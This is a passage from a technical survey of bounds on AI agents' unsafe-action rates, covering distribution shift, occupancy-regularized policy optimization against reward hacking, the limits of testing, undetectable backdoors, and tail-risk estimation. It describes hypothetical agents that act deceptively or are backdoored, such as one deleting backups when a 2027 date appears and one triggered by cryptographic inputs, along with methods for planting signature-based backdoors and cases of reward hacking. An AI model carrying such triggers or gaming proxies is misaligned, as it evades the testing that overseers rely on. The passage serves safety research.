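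The smoothness condition often fails. A deterministic policy's $u(s)$ jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of any unsafe region, and inserting "not" into a user's request can make a safe command unsafe. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) gives a similar bound for changing environments. If the dynamics and the safety cost vary smoothly, the chance of entering an unsafe state rises by at most $L$ times the size of the change. The paper only sketches the proof. Its method uses past runs to calibrate how large a change the agent can recover from, then restricts the agent's actions when it predicts a larger one, but it doesn't estimate $L$. In a simulated motorway merge, violations in the 1,000 steps after a change in traffic fell from 6.9% of steps to 4.4% with this method. Traffic changed at about half of all steps, so these windows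 overlap heavily and the result is weak evidence about recovery from a single change.

The next table compares the bounds. The third column uses limits of different sizes, but the last column applies every bound to the same shift, in which the file agent's share of rare states rises from 0.1% to 1%. The true rate after that shift is 0.0020.

| Known about the shift | Bound on the new rate | Example with $R = 0.0001$ | File agent |
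|---|---|---|---|
| Density ratio at most $C$ | $CR$ | 0.001 for $C = 10$ | 0.0021 |
| Total variation $\delta$ | $R + \delta$ | 0.0101 for $\delta = 0.01$ | 0.0092 |
| KL divergence $D$, by Pinsker | $R + \sqrt{D/2}$ | 0.22 for $D = 0.1$ | 0.084 |
| KL divergence $D$, binary form | largest $q$ with $\mathrm{kl}(q \Vert R) \le D$ | 0.023 for $D = 0.1$ | 0.0059 |
| Chi-squared divergence | $R + \sqrt{R(1-R)\chi^2}$ | 0.0033 for $\chi^2 = 0.1$ | 0.0043 |
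| Wasserstein distance $W$ | $R + LW$ | 0.0011 for $LW = 0.001$ | no usable $L$ |

### When the policy changes

Retraining can change both $u(s)$ and the states that the agent visits. The *performance difference lemma* separates the two effects exactly. Let $V(s)$ be the expected discounted number of unsafe actions when the old policy $\pi$ starts in state $s$. The *advantage* $A(s,a)$ is the change in that number if the agent takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ afterwards:

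$$A(s,a) = c(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] - V(s),$$

where $c(s,a)$ is 1 for an unsafe action and 0 otherwise. (Here, a positive advantage is bad.) Now run the new policy $\pi'$ and add up the discounted advantages along the way. Each $\gamma V(s')$ cancels the $-V(s)$ of the next step, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t A(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}[V(s_0)].$$

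The right-hand side is the new policy's expected total minus the old one's. Multiplying by $1-\gamma$ turns totals into rates:

$$R(\pi') - R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi'},\,a \sim \pi'}[A(s,a)].$$

Suppose the file agent can leave a rare state only by asking the user to settle a conflict. The old version asks with probability 0.5 per step and the retrained version with probability 0.0045. In rare states, $u(s)$ is 0.2 for both. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a routine starting state, retraining raises the share of steps spent in rare states from about 0.1% to 3.3%, and the unsafe-action rate from 0.00021 to 0.0066. In a rare state, the new policy's average advantage is 0.194, because failing to ask exposes the agent to more risky steps later. By the lemma, multiplying this by the 3.3% of steps that the new policy spends in rare states gives the whole increase, 0.0064.

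The lemma requires the new policy's states, which a developer doesn't have before running that policy. If the developer uses the old policy's share of 0.1% instead, the predicted increase is 0.00019, about 1/34 of the correct value.

### Average and maximum divergence

A limit on how far the policy moves also limits this error. Let $\Delta(s)$ be the total variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities in state $s$. Start both policies in the same state and let them share random events, as in the proof for behaviour cloning. While the runs are together in state $s$, they separate with probability $\Delta(s)$. The states at step $t$ can differ only if the runs separated earlier, so the total variation distance between the two occupancy measures is at most

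$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \sum_{k<t} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim p_k}[\Delta(s)] = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_\pi}[\Delta(s)],$$

where $p_k$ is the distribution of the old policy's state at step $k$. Let $\epsilon_A$ be the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average advantage. Replacing the new states in the lemma by the old ones then gives

$$R(\pi') \le R(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_\pi,\,a \sim \pi'}[A(s,a)] + \frac{2\gamma\epsilon_A}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_\pi}[\Delta(s)].$$

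For the file agent, $\Delta(s)$ is 0.4955 in rare states and 0 elsewhere, so its average over the old policy's states is about 0.0005. The occupancy measure can therefore move by at most 0.048 (it actually moves by 0.032), and the rate is at most 0.019. Using the maximum of $\Delta(s)$ instead of its average would give a limit of 49 on the movement, which is useless because the movement can't exceed 1.

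Trust region policy optimization, a 2015 method that limits how far each update moves a policy, started from a bound that used the largest KL divergence in any state. A developer can't find that maximum from a sample of states, and limiting it would also block drastic changes in states that the agent almost never visits, so the practical algorithm limited the average instead. Constrained policy optimization, a 2017 method for keeping average costs below a limit, came with a proof that the average over the old policy's states is enough because, as explained above, the two runs can only separate in a state that the old policy visits.

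Like other limits on averages, this bound covers only one starting distribution and environment. It also still contains a maximum over states, $\epsilon_A$, which cannot be determined from a sample either. A uniform bound on the old policy would carry over to the new one if developers limited the ratio of new to old action probabilities in every state.

### A bound above the largest possible loss

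Even when a maximum divergence is known, the resulting bound can be empty. Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, study a filter that adjusts a learned driving policy. At each step, it plans a short trajectory that avoids obstacles and stays close to manoeuvres the policy considers likely, then carries out the first action. To limit how much reward this costs, they combine Pinsker's inequality with the performance difference lemma, which they credit to a 2002 paper by Kakade and Langford. If $\bar\delta$ is the largest KL divergence between the filtered and original policies in any feasible state, and $\epsilon$ is the largest absolute advantage, the loss in expected total reward is at most

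$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\bar\delta}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\bar\delta = 0.0001$ and $\epsilon = 1$, the bound is 140. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the discounted total can't exceed 100, so the policy can't lose more than 100 whatever the filter does. The divergence $\bar\delta$ would have to fall below about 0.00005 for the bound to rule out any possible loss, and to about $5 \times 10^{-9}$ for it to limit the loss to 1.

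Most of the looseness is avoidable. The old policy's average advantage is zero in every state, so the filtered policy's average advantage there is at most $2\epsilon\,\Delta(s)$ in size, and Pinsker's inequality limits $\Delta(s)$ to $\sqrt{\bar\delta/2}$. The lemma then limits the loss to

$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\bar\delta},$$

which is 1.4 for the same numbers. Because the divergence limit holds in every state, it doesn't matter which states the filtered policy reaches. The second factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ pays for moving from the new policy's states to the old one's, and a uniform limit makes that step unnecessary. The factor can come back through $\epsilon$, however, because a single action can change the total by up to 100.

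Jun and Joa assume that $\bar\delta$ is finite and don't derive a value for it. This is a strong assumption for continuous actions, because a filter that outputs one exact steering angle has infinite KL divergence from a policy that spreads its probability smoothly over angles. Their evidence for the filter is experimental. In 100 simulated parking scenarios, the filtered car reached a parking goal in 98 with a one-second planning horizon and in 99 with a two-second horizon, and it never collided. Its average reward was between 326 and 366, compared with 528 for the unfiltered policy in a car park without obstacles.

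### Similar actions, different states

A small change in a policy's actions can change where the agent spends its time. Suppose a car on a coastal road has a 0.0001 chance per step of driving off a cliff, after which it stays off the road. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it spends about 1% of its discounted time off the road. If the chance rises to 0.01, that share rises to about 50%. Yet each action probability has changed by less than 0.01, and the KL divergence between the two action distributions is only 0.036 nats.

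*Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses the example of a cliff road to argue that developers should limit changes in the states a policy visits rather than changes in its actions. The paper is about *reward hacking*, in which a policy scores highly on a proxy reward, a flawed stand-in for the real goal, but does badly on the goal itself. In a traffic simulation, for example, a policy rewarded for average speed made automated cars block the on-ramps, so that traffic on the motorway flowed freely while drivers on the ramps stayed stuck.

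The latest version of the work, *Correlated Proxies*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025, defines the problem through correlation. Over the state-action pairs that a trusted *base policy* visits, the proxy has correlation $r$ with the true reward. Outside those pairs, the two can diverge in any way. Let $g$ be a new policy's gain in proxy reward over the base policy, in units of the proxy's standard deviation, and let $\chi^2$ be the chi-squared divergence of its state-action occupancy measure from the base policy's. If the new policy visits no pair that the base policy never visits, its gain in true reward, in standard deviations, is at least

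$$\frac{1}{r}\left(g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The proof applies the Cauchy–Schwarz step from the chi-squared bound to the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain, which has variance $1-r^2$. With $g = 0.4$ and $\chi^2 = 0.25$, the guaranteed gain is 0.20 when $r = 0.9$ but −0.07 when $r = 0.5$.

The theorem also covers unsafe actions, if the true reward is −1 for each unsafe action and 0 otherwise. For a base policy with an unsafe-action rate of 0.0001, the standard deviation of the true reward is 0.01, so the second case allows the rate to rise to about 0.0008. Without the proxy, the chi-squared bound would allow a rate of 0.0051. The improvement depends on knowing the correlation $r$, and a developer who could measure it would already have a way to recognise unsafe actions in the base policy's runs.

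Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a negative result about penalties that increase with an average divergence between the new and old action probabilities. The divergence can be any from a broad class that includes KL and chi-squared. For any such penalty, there is an environment in which some policy scores better than the base policy on the proxy, even after the penalty, but worse on the true reward. In their construction, the true reward is higher for staying in one state and the proxy is higher for leaving it. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the base policy leaves with probability 0.001 per step and the new policy with probability 0.002, which cuts the time spent in the good state by a third.

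The negative result doesn't contradict the bound behind constrained policy optimization, which limits how much the visited states can change when the actions stay close. That bound contains the factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so it weakens as runs get longer. In the negative result, the penalty is fixed first, and then an environment is chosen with runs long enough for that penalty to fail.

Laidlaw and colleagues have to estimate the occupancy divergence to penalize it in training, since there is no formula for it in a large environment. Their algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), trains a second network to distinguish the new policy's state-action pairs from the base policy's. The network's output estimates the logarithm of the density ratio, and the algorithm subtracts a penalty from the reward where the ratio is high. The table gives the median true reward over five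 training runs, with the best penalty strength for each method; higher is better. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Best penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on state-action occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
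| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

The insulin task shows the mechanism most clearly. The proxy includes the cost of insulin, so a policy trained with an action penalty gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step. Every dose looks normal, but the simulated patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. An occupancy penalty prevents this because it applies directly to the glucose levels.

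The results also depend on what the occupancy measure includes. A chi-squared penalty on states alone did better than the state-action version in the pandemic task (−10.68) but scored only −2.18 in traffic, worse than the penalties on actions. The table reports each method at the strength that gave the highest true reward, which a developer normally wouldn't know. Occupancy penalties, however, worked over a wider range of strengths.

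Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, call ORPO's worst-case guarantee weak. They calculate the worst true reward that is consistent with the correlation and train the policy against it. The guaranteed gain becomes

$$r g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}.$$

For $g = 0.4$ and $\chi^2 = 0.25$, this is 0.23 instead of 0.20 at $r = 0.9$, and −0.06 instead of −0.07 at $r = 0.5$, so the theoretical improvement is small in these cases. They report better worst-case rewards than ORPO in all five of their test environments. Their analysis also shows that no constraint applies in states the base policy never visits, and the worst-case reward can be arbitrarily bad there. An unsafe-action rate is more limited, because each step counts for at most 1. If the new policy spends 1% of its steps in such states, they add at most 0.01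 to its rate.

### Occupancy over whole contexts

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for chatbots that give a single response to each prompt, penalising divergence in actions is equivalent to penalising divergence in occupancy, because the policy affects only the responses and not the prompts. The usual RLHF penalty is therefore already an occupancy penalty in this setting, although the form of divergence still matters. With a large reward model standing in for the true reward, training with a chi-squared penalty scored 16.94 and training with the standard KL penalty scored 16.81, compared with 16.37 for the base model and 9.16 for training with no penalty.

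Laidlaw and colleagues expect penalties on occupancy measures and penalties on action probabilities to stop being equivalent once developers train agents over many turns or with tools. For KL divergence, this depends on how a state is defined. If the state is the whole context, the probability of reaching it is the product of the starting probability, the environment's transition probabilities and the policy's action probabilities. In the ratio between two policies, everything except the action probabilities cancels. The KL divergence between the occupancy measures is then exactly $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the average KL divergence between the action probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a version of this for deterministic token-by-token generation, but the same cancellation also holds when tool outputs are random. Penalising occupancy over whole contexts is therefore the same as penalising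 actions more strongly.

To get a different penalty, a developer would have to compare a coarser description of the state, such as which files exist and how many copies each one has. Two commands that delete the same folder in different ways would then count as the same, while a slightly higher chance of deleting the last copy of a file would change the occupancy measure and accumulate over the run. The bound would cover only the kinds of harm that the description records. For example, an agent that emailed a file to a stranger but left every file in place would show no divergence.

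## Can testing establish a bound that holds in every state?

Developers who cannot prove a uniform bound usually run tests instead. The simplest test draws $n$ states independently from a test distribution $d$, lets the policy act once in each, and counts the unsafe actions. Every trial has the same probability of failure, $R(d)$, however much $u(s)$ varies between states, so the test is clean with probability $(1-R)^n$. The highest rate that would still give a clean test 5% of the time is

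$$R = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A developer who sees no failure in 3,000 trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.001. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure.

The bound applies to $R(d)$, not to $u(s)$. In its quiet folder, the file agent has a rate of 0.00021 and passes a 3,000-trial test 53% of the time. When it passes, the bound of 0.001 is correct for that folder, but the same agent's rate in the busy folder is 0.02, 20 times the bound.

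The trials also have to be independent, which consecutive steps of one run are not. If the steps within a run tend to be all safe or all unsafe, three runs of 1,000 safe steps are closer to three trials than to 3,000. A developer can avoid this problem by sampling one step from each run or by counting each run as a single trial. If each run counts as one trial, 3,000 runs without an unsafe action bound the share of runs with any unsafe action at about 0.1%.

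Testing can establish a uniform bound if there are few enough states to test each one. A 4×4 Frozen Lake has 16 squares, so a developer can place a deterministic policy on each square and check its move. If the policy samples its moves, about 5,800 trials on each square without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that $u(s)$ is at most 0.001 on all 16. Establishing a uniform bound is harder when there are too many states to visit.

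### Two policies that pass the same test

Suppose two policies act identically, and safely, except in a set of states with probability 0.0001 under the test distribution. In those states, one policy always acts safely and the other always acts unsafely. Their best uniform bounds are 0 and 1. A test can reveal the difference only if some trial lands in the set, and 3,000 trials all miss it with probability

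$$0.9999^{3000} \approx 74\%.$$

If no trial reaches a state where the two policies differ, both produce the same results, and better analysis cannot tell them apart. A rule that approves the safe policy 95% of the time also approves the unsafe one at least 69% of the time. If the states where they differ have a total probability of 0.0001, a 95% chance of reaching one takes about 30,000 trials. If the probability is one in a billion, it takes about 3 billion. A deployed service that takes 10 million steps a day would enter states with a total probability of 0.0001 about 1,000 times a day.

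No number of trials can reveal a failure that occurs only in states with probability zero under the test distribution. For example, the test conversations a company collected in 2026 might contain no context dated 2027. An agent that deletes backups whenever its context shows a 2027 date would then pass every test drawn from them. The company could add contexts with later dates, but only if it thought the date might matter.

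### The impossibility of conditional guarantees

Statisticians have a formal version of this argument for prediction sets, which are ranges of answers that should contain the true one with a stated probability. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor who tells patients how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. If the doctor's ranges have 95% *marginal coverage*, they are right for 95% of patients on average, but they could be wrong for every patient under 25. *Conditional coverage* requires them to be right with 95% probability for each kind of patient.

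Split conformal prediction is an easy way to guarantee marginal coverage without knowing the distribution of patients. It fits a model to half of the data and measures the model's errors on the other half. With 999 patients in the second half, the doctor takes the 950th smallest error and puts a margin of that size around each new prediction. If a new patient comes from the same population, the new error is equally likely to have any rank among all 1,000 errors, so it falls within the margin at least 95% of the time.

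Vovk in 2012 and Lei and Wasserman in 2014 proved that no useful method can guarantee conditional coverage for every distribution. The proof is short when there are only two labels, "safe" and "unsafe". A state $s_0$, such as one exact position of a robot, can have probability zero but lie among states that do occur. Two worlds could then differ only in whether the policy's action in $s_0$ is safe. The data almost surely don't include $s_0$, so the method's prediction set for $s_0$ has the same distribution in both worlds. To include the correct label at least 95% of the time in each world, the set must contain "safe" with probability at least 95% and "unsafe" with probability at least 95%. It therefore contains at least 1.9 of the two labels on average.

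A method that ignores the data does equally well by giving both labels 95% of the time and no label otherwise. In *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026) prove more generally that with $k$ labels, the set must contain at least $0.95k$ of them on average. They replace the labels at $s_0$ with uniformly random ones, a change that will not appear in any data set. If the answer can be any real number, the expected length of the range is infinite at almost every point that has probability zero.

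The comparison of two worlds also applies to unsafe-action rates. Suppose a procedure uses the results of random trials to compute an upper bound on $u(s_0)$ that is correct at least 95% of the time for every policy. When $u(s_0) = 1$, the procedure must output 1 at least 95% of the time. Because $s_0$ has probability zero, the results don't depend on $u(s_0)$, so the procedure must output 1 just as often for a policy that is perfectly safe in $s_0$. If $s_0$ instead has probability 0.0001, 3,000 trials include it 26% of the time, and the procedure must still output 1 at least 69% of the time for a policy that is safe there. This second case is the relevant one for language models, because their contexts are discrete and can each have a tiny positive probability.

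Other parts of the theory do not carry over. A statistician can only observe how a patient responds, but a developer can run the policy in any chosen state, read its action probabilities or analyse its weights. The theorem limits what anyone can infer from random trials, but it doesn't rule out a proof based on how the policy works. Coverage also differs from safety, since a set-valued predictor can include the right label for 95% of actions however many of those actions are unsafe.

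### What extra assumptions cost

Barber and colleagues look for a compromise between the two kinds of coverage by requiring 95% coverage in every group of patients that makes up at least a share $\delta$ of the population. A method can achieve this by keeping its marginal error rate at or below $0.05\,\delta$, since any such group with an error rate above 5% would exceed that total by itself. For groups of 10% or more, this means 99.5% marginal coverage and much wider ranges. They prove that no method can meet the requirement with ranges whose expected length is substantially shorter than this simple method's.

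The density-ratio bound $CR$ gives a similar limit for unsafe actions. If a group $G$ makes up a share $d(G)$ of the test distribution, its rate of unsafe actions is at most $R(d)/d(G)$. After 3,000 clean trials, the bound is 1% for any group that makes up 10% of states and 10% for any group that makes up 1%. There is no useful bound for groups that make up 0.1% or less.

Stronger guarantees need an assumption about the policy. Suppose $u(s)$ varies smoothly, and a developer divides the state space into cells so small that $u(s)$ changes by at most 0.001 within each one. If the average of $u(s)$ in a cell is at most 0.001, then $u(s)$ is at most 0.002 everywhere in that cell. For a robot whose state consists of its position on the floor and its heading, dividing each of the three dimensions into 10 gives 1,000 cells. About 10 million clean trials, split equally among the cells, would show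 with 95% confidence that $u(s)$ is at most 0.002 in every state.

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 20 dimensions there are $10^{20}$ cells, and testing each one once would take about 3 million years at a million trials per second. As with the Wasserstein bound, deterministic policies that are unsafe in only some states violate the smoothness assumption.

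Choosing the groups in advance requires less testing. With 100 groups, about 7,600 trials without a failure in each are enough to show with 95% confidence that every group's failure rate is below 0.001. The overall rate then stays below 0.001 however the shares of the groups change. This bound doesn't cover changes within a group, such as the swap from source code to database edits that raised the file agent's failure rate in rare states from 0.2 to 0.65. For prediction sets, Barber and colleagues adapt split conformal prediction to guarantee coverage in every group from a restricted class, such as groups of similar patients. How small the sets can be depends on how complex that class is.

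### Operational profiles in software engineering

A program's failure rate also depends on how people use it, so software engineers faced the same problem before machine learning researchers did. John Musa, who worked on software reliability at Bell Laboratories, promoted the *operational profile*, a list of the operations users perform and the probability of each. Testers draw their test cases from the profile, and the failure rate they report applies to that profile.

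If they also record a rate for each operation, they can recalculate the total for new users by changing the weights.

Even if test states occur exactly as often as they do in real use, testing cannot practically establish very low failure rates. In the early 1990s, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered flight-control software, which is typically required to have at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 340 years on a thousand.

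Running several separately written programs and taking a vote can make failure rarer if the programs fail independently. Three programs that each fail once in 1,000 hours would then all fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli objected that confirming independence at that level would need the same infeasible amount of testing.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 with Bayesian statistics. Suppose an engineer starts out regarding every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After $n$ clean trials, the probability that the next $m$ are also clean is

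$$\int_0^1 (n+1)(1-R)^{n+m}\,dR = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}.$$

After 3,000 clean trials, there is only a 50% chance that the next 3,000 will be clean. To raise that chance to 99%, the engineer needs about 297,000 clean trials. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that anyone confident of an extremely low failure rate after a test must have had strong reasons to expect it beforehand, for example from the way the software was designed.

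### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The unsafe states in the two-policy argument are rare, but a determined tester might still find them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) shows that a malicious developer can make finding such states computationally infeasible. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company secretly adds a *backdoor*, a way to reverse the classifier's decision on any application by making tiny changes to the application.

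One of their constructions uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check with a public key. The company makes the classifier check whether small details of the application, such as the last digits of the requested amount, form a valid signature. If they do, the classifier reverses its decision. The bank would have to forge a signature to find an application on which the altered classifier differs from the original. The result assumes that forging signatures is infeasible and that the bank can only submit applications and read the decisions. Someone who inspected the code might notice the signature check.

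Another construction remains hidden even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. The company runs a standard algorithm on the bank's own data, but tampers with the random numbers that the algorithm uses. Two kinds of simple model allow this, and each relies on its own assumption:

| Model | Problem that must be hard to solve |
|---|---|
| Random Fourier features, which pass data through randomly chosen waves | Continuous Learning With Errors, which is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) |
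| Network with one hidden layer | Sparse principal component analysis, whose hardness follows from that of finding a fully connected group planted in a random graph |

If these assumptions hold, any efficient test that approves honestly trained models will approve the backdoored ones almost as often. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a backdoored model can be indistinguishable from one that resists all small changes to its input, even though *every* input can be changed slightly to reverse the model's output. For a policy that chooses between a safe and an unsafe action, the average rate of unsafe actions would be close to zero on ordinary inputs, but the supremum over all inputs would be 1.

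Some safety proofs may still be possible. If an efficient program could prove the safety of every honestly trained model of some kind, it would fail on a backdoored one and so expose it. In that case, models of that kind can't have undetectable backdoors. The bank could also require a proof that the company trained the model correctly with properly random numbers, though producing one takes much more computation than the training itself. Further training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor, because the signature backdoor can be built to survive it. Adding random noise to each input can disable a backdoor, but only if the bank knows roughly how large the attacker's changes to the input are.

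Attackers who control only the training labels have less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, observes that when a training procedure installs a backdoor from labelled examples, it also learns the rule that triggers the backdoor. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same procedure and recover the rule, so the attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard to learn. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker's success and the defender's recovery rose together when the rule was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

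However, the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and a tester who has never seen a failure has none. Kaneko distinguishes recovering a trigger from discovering that one exists, and the result covers only recovery. It also does not defeat the 2022 constructions, because they work through random numbers or direct changes to the model.

### Searching for failures

Random trials are an inefficient way to find rare failures, even when nobody has hidden them. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that developers may be able to obtain worst-case guarantees by combining adversarial search, verification and transparency. He aims to rule out only those failures in which a system remains competent but works towards the wrong goal.

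In adversarial search, a second system looks for inputs that make the policy fail, and developers then train the policy on them. But a failed search does not prove that no failures remain. Christiano imagines that finding the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds. A year of searching would then find 24 failures, and a million times as much searching would find about 20 more. If deployment amounts to a million times as much searching as the test, users will encounter those 20.

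Some failures are easy to describe but hard to trigger. A model could behave well until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. No adversary could produce that input today, but somebody may publish the factors later. Christiano therefore suggests letting the adversary describe a class of inputs or change the model's internal activations. An adversary that can change the activations too freely can make any model fail, including one that would not fail on any real input.

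Verification means trying to prove that no input causes a failure. It requires a precise definition of failure, which is hard to give for a general assistant, and proofs about large networks are very difficult. Christiano suggests that developers could train the model to be easy to verify and use a slower, trusted model to define failure. Critics reply that a proof might need far more queries to that slow model than training does. Christiano thinks the extra computation could be modest if the property is easy to satisfy, and at least one critic accepts that the objection isn't decisive.

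Transparency means examining a network's internal computation. Christiano argues that training makes a part of a network competent only if that part does something during training. A competent but harmful response would therefore rely on parts already active on ordinary inputs, where researchers can study them. The objection is that no one can guarantee that their tools reveal every dangerous mechanism. If developers keep retraining a model to remove the problems they find, they may be left with the ones they can't recognise. Transparency could make a policy safer without giving a bound on $u(s)$.

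### Estimating tail risk from a network's internals

One can also estimate the probability of a failure without ever finding one. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the example of a detector that flags an action as catastrophic only when 20 internal quantities are all large. If each is large on 1% of inputs and they are independent, one can calculate that the probability of a flag is $(1/100)^{20} = 10^{-40}$, even though no test would ever find such an input.

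The proposal estimates such quantities by approximating the distribution of a network's activations at one layer, for instance as a Gaussian, and using it to calculate the distribution at the next. These estimates can be badly wrong. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next computes the same function again and checks that the answers match. They always match, but a method that treats the answers as independent coin tosses gives a probability of 50%. Accurate estimation for arbitrary networks is also NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient algorithm for it. The Alignment Research Center hopes only to notice when a network has learned to cause a catastrophe deliberately.

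Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested such methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. For eight simple distributions of random text, they estimated how often a given token would be the model's top choice. They picked tokens with true probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, which they measured with about 4 billion samples. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so ordinary sampling would nearly always have missed the token.

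Their most accurate methods used *importance sampling*, which draws inputs from a distribution $q$ that favours the rare output and then corrects for the change. If $p$ is the original distribution and $F$ the set of inputs that produce the output, then

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}(x \in F) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[x \in F]\right].$$

For example, if 1% of the inputs from $q$ produce the output and each of them is 100,000 times likelier under $q$ than under $p$, the original probability is $10^{-7}$. Importance sampling still requires finding inputs in $F$. An alternative, quadratic logit decomposition, splits each activation into two parts and recombines the parts from different inputs as if they were independent, so the 65,000 samples provide about 4 billion combinations. It was less accurate than importance sampling but better than ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton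 remain interested in it because search cannot work for some models. If a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, finding an input that produces a particular output is infeasible, but the output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

Their comparison was somewhat generous because they adjusted each method's outputs before scoring, using the true probabilities, which a developer would not know. They did this because many of the estimates were exactly zero, which their scoring formula could not handle. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) proposes a score that accepts zeros and lets the user decide how heavily to penalise underestimates. It also proposes a method that reaches a rare event through a series of more likely steps, so that eight steps with probability 1/10 each give a probability of $10^{-8}$.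 The method searches among internal activations instead of texts, which makes estimates of zero less common.

When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the new method beat quadratic logit decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized heavily, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu suggest that such a method may be preferable for auditing catastrophic risk. Neither method gives an upper bound with a known error probability, so an estimate of $10^{-8}$ is weaker evidence than a test without failures that has enough samples to support a bound of $10^{-8}$.

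The newest result from the Alignment Research Center is a method that is more efficient than sampling on a different kind of network. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study simple layered networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs. Their algorithm tracks the mean, covariance and higher-order statistics of the activations from layer to layer, without ever running the network on an input. For a fixed number of layers of width $n$ and a sufficiently small target error, it reaches that error about $n$ times faster than sampling, up to a constant factor.

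The algorithm's advantage over sampling extends to rare events. On networks of width 256, with a computing budget comparable to 5,695 samples, its relative error was below 30% for probabilities around 2 in a million. With the same budget, sampling is worse than always guessing zero once the probability is below about 1 in 5,700. The guarantees don't yet cover trained networks, and Wu, Lecomte and colleagues expect that extending them will require information about how training shaped the weights.

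All of these methods estimate an average over a chosen distribution $\nu$. In principle, an average can give a bound in every state, because a single term of a sum of non-negative numbers cannot exceed the total:

$$\nu(s)\,u(s) \le R(\nu), \qquad \text{so} \qquad u(s) \le \frac{R(\nu)}{\nu(s)}.$$

If $\nu$ is uniform over the $10^{500{,}000}$ contexts of a language model, showing that $u(s)$ is at most 0.001 in all of them would require an average of at most $10^{-500{,}003}$. A narrower distribution allows a higher average, but it has to include the inputs that matter. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that a deceptive model could behave well until it receives an input that testers cannot produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle. It hopes to build estimates that use all the information the model has about the inputs it will encounter.

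## Does any low bound hold for every prompt given to a language model?

Repeated sampling has ruled out a low uniform bound for several small language models, and the evidence on larger models does not establish one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five open-weight chat models trained to refuse them. The requests came from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, and contained no jailbreaks (tricks to get round a model's safety training). Here the state $s$ is the request and the action is the whole answer, so $u(s)$ is the probability of a harmful answer.

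Each model first answered every request once, always choosing the most likely token. It then answered every request 10,000 times at temperature 1, sampling each token with the probability the model assigned to it. A second model graded how useful each answer would be to someone with a harmful aim.

| Model | Harmful answer when always choosing the likeliest token | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
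|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% of requests | 99.5% of requests |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

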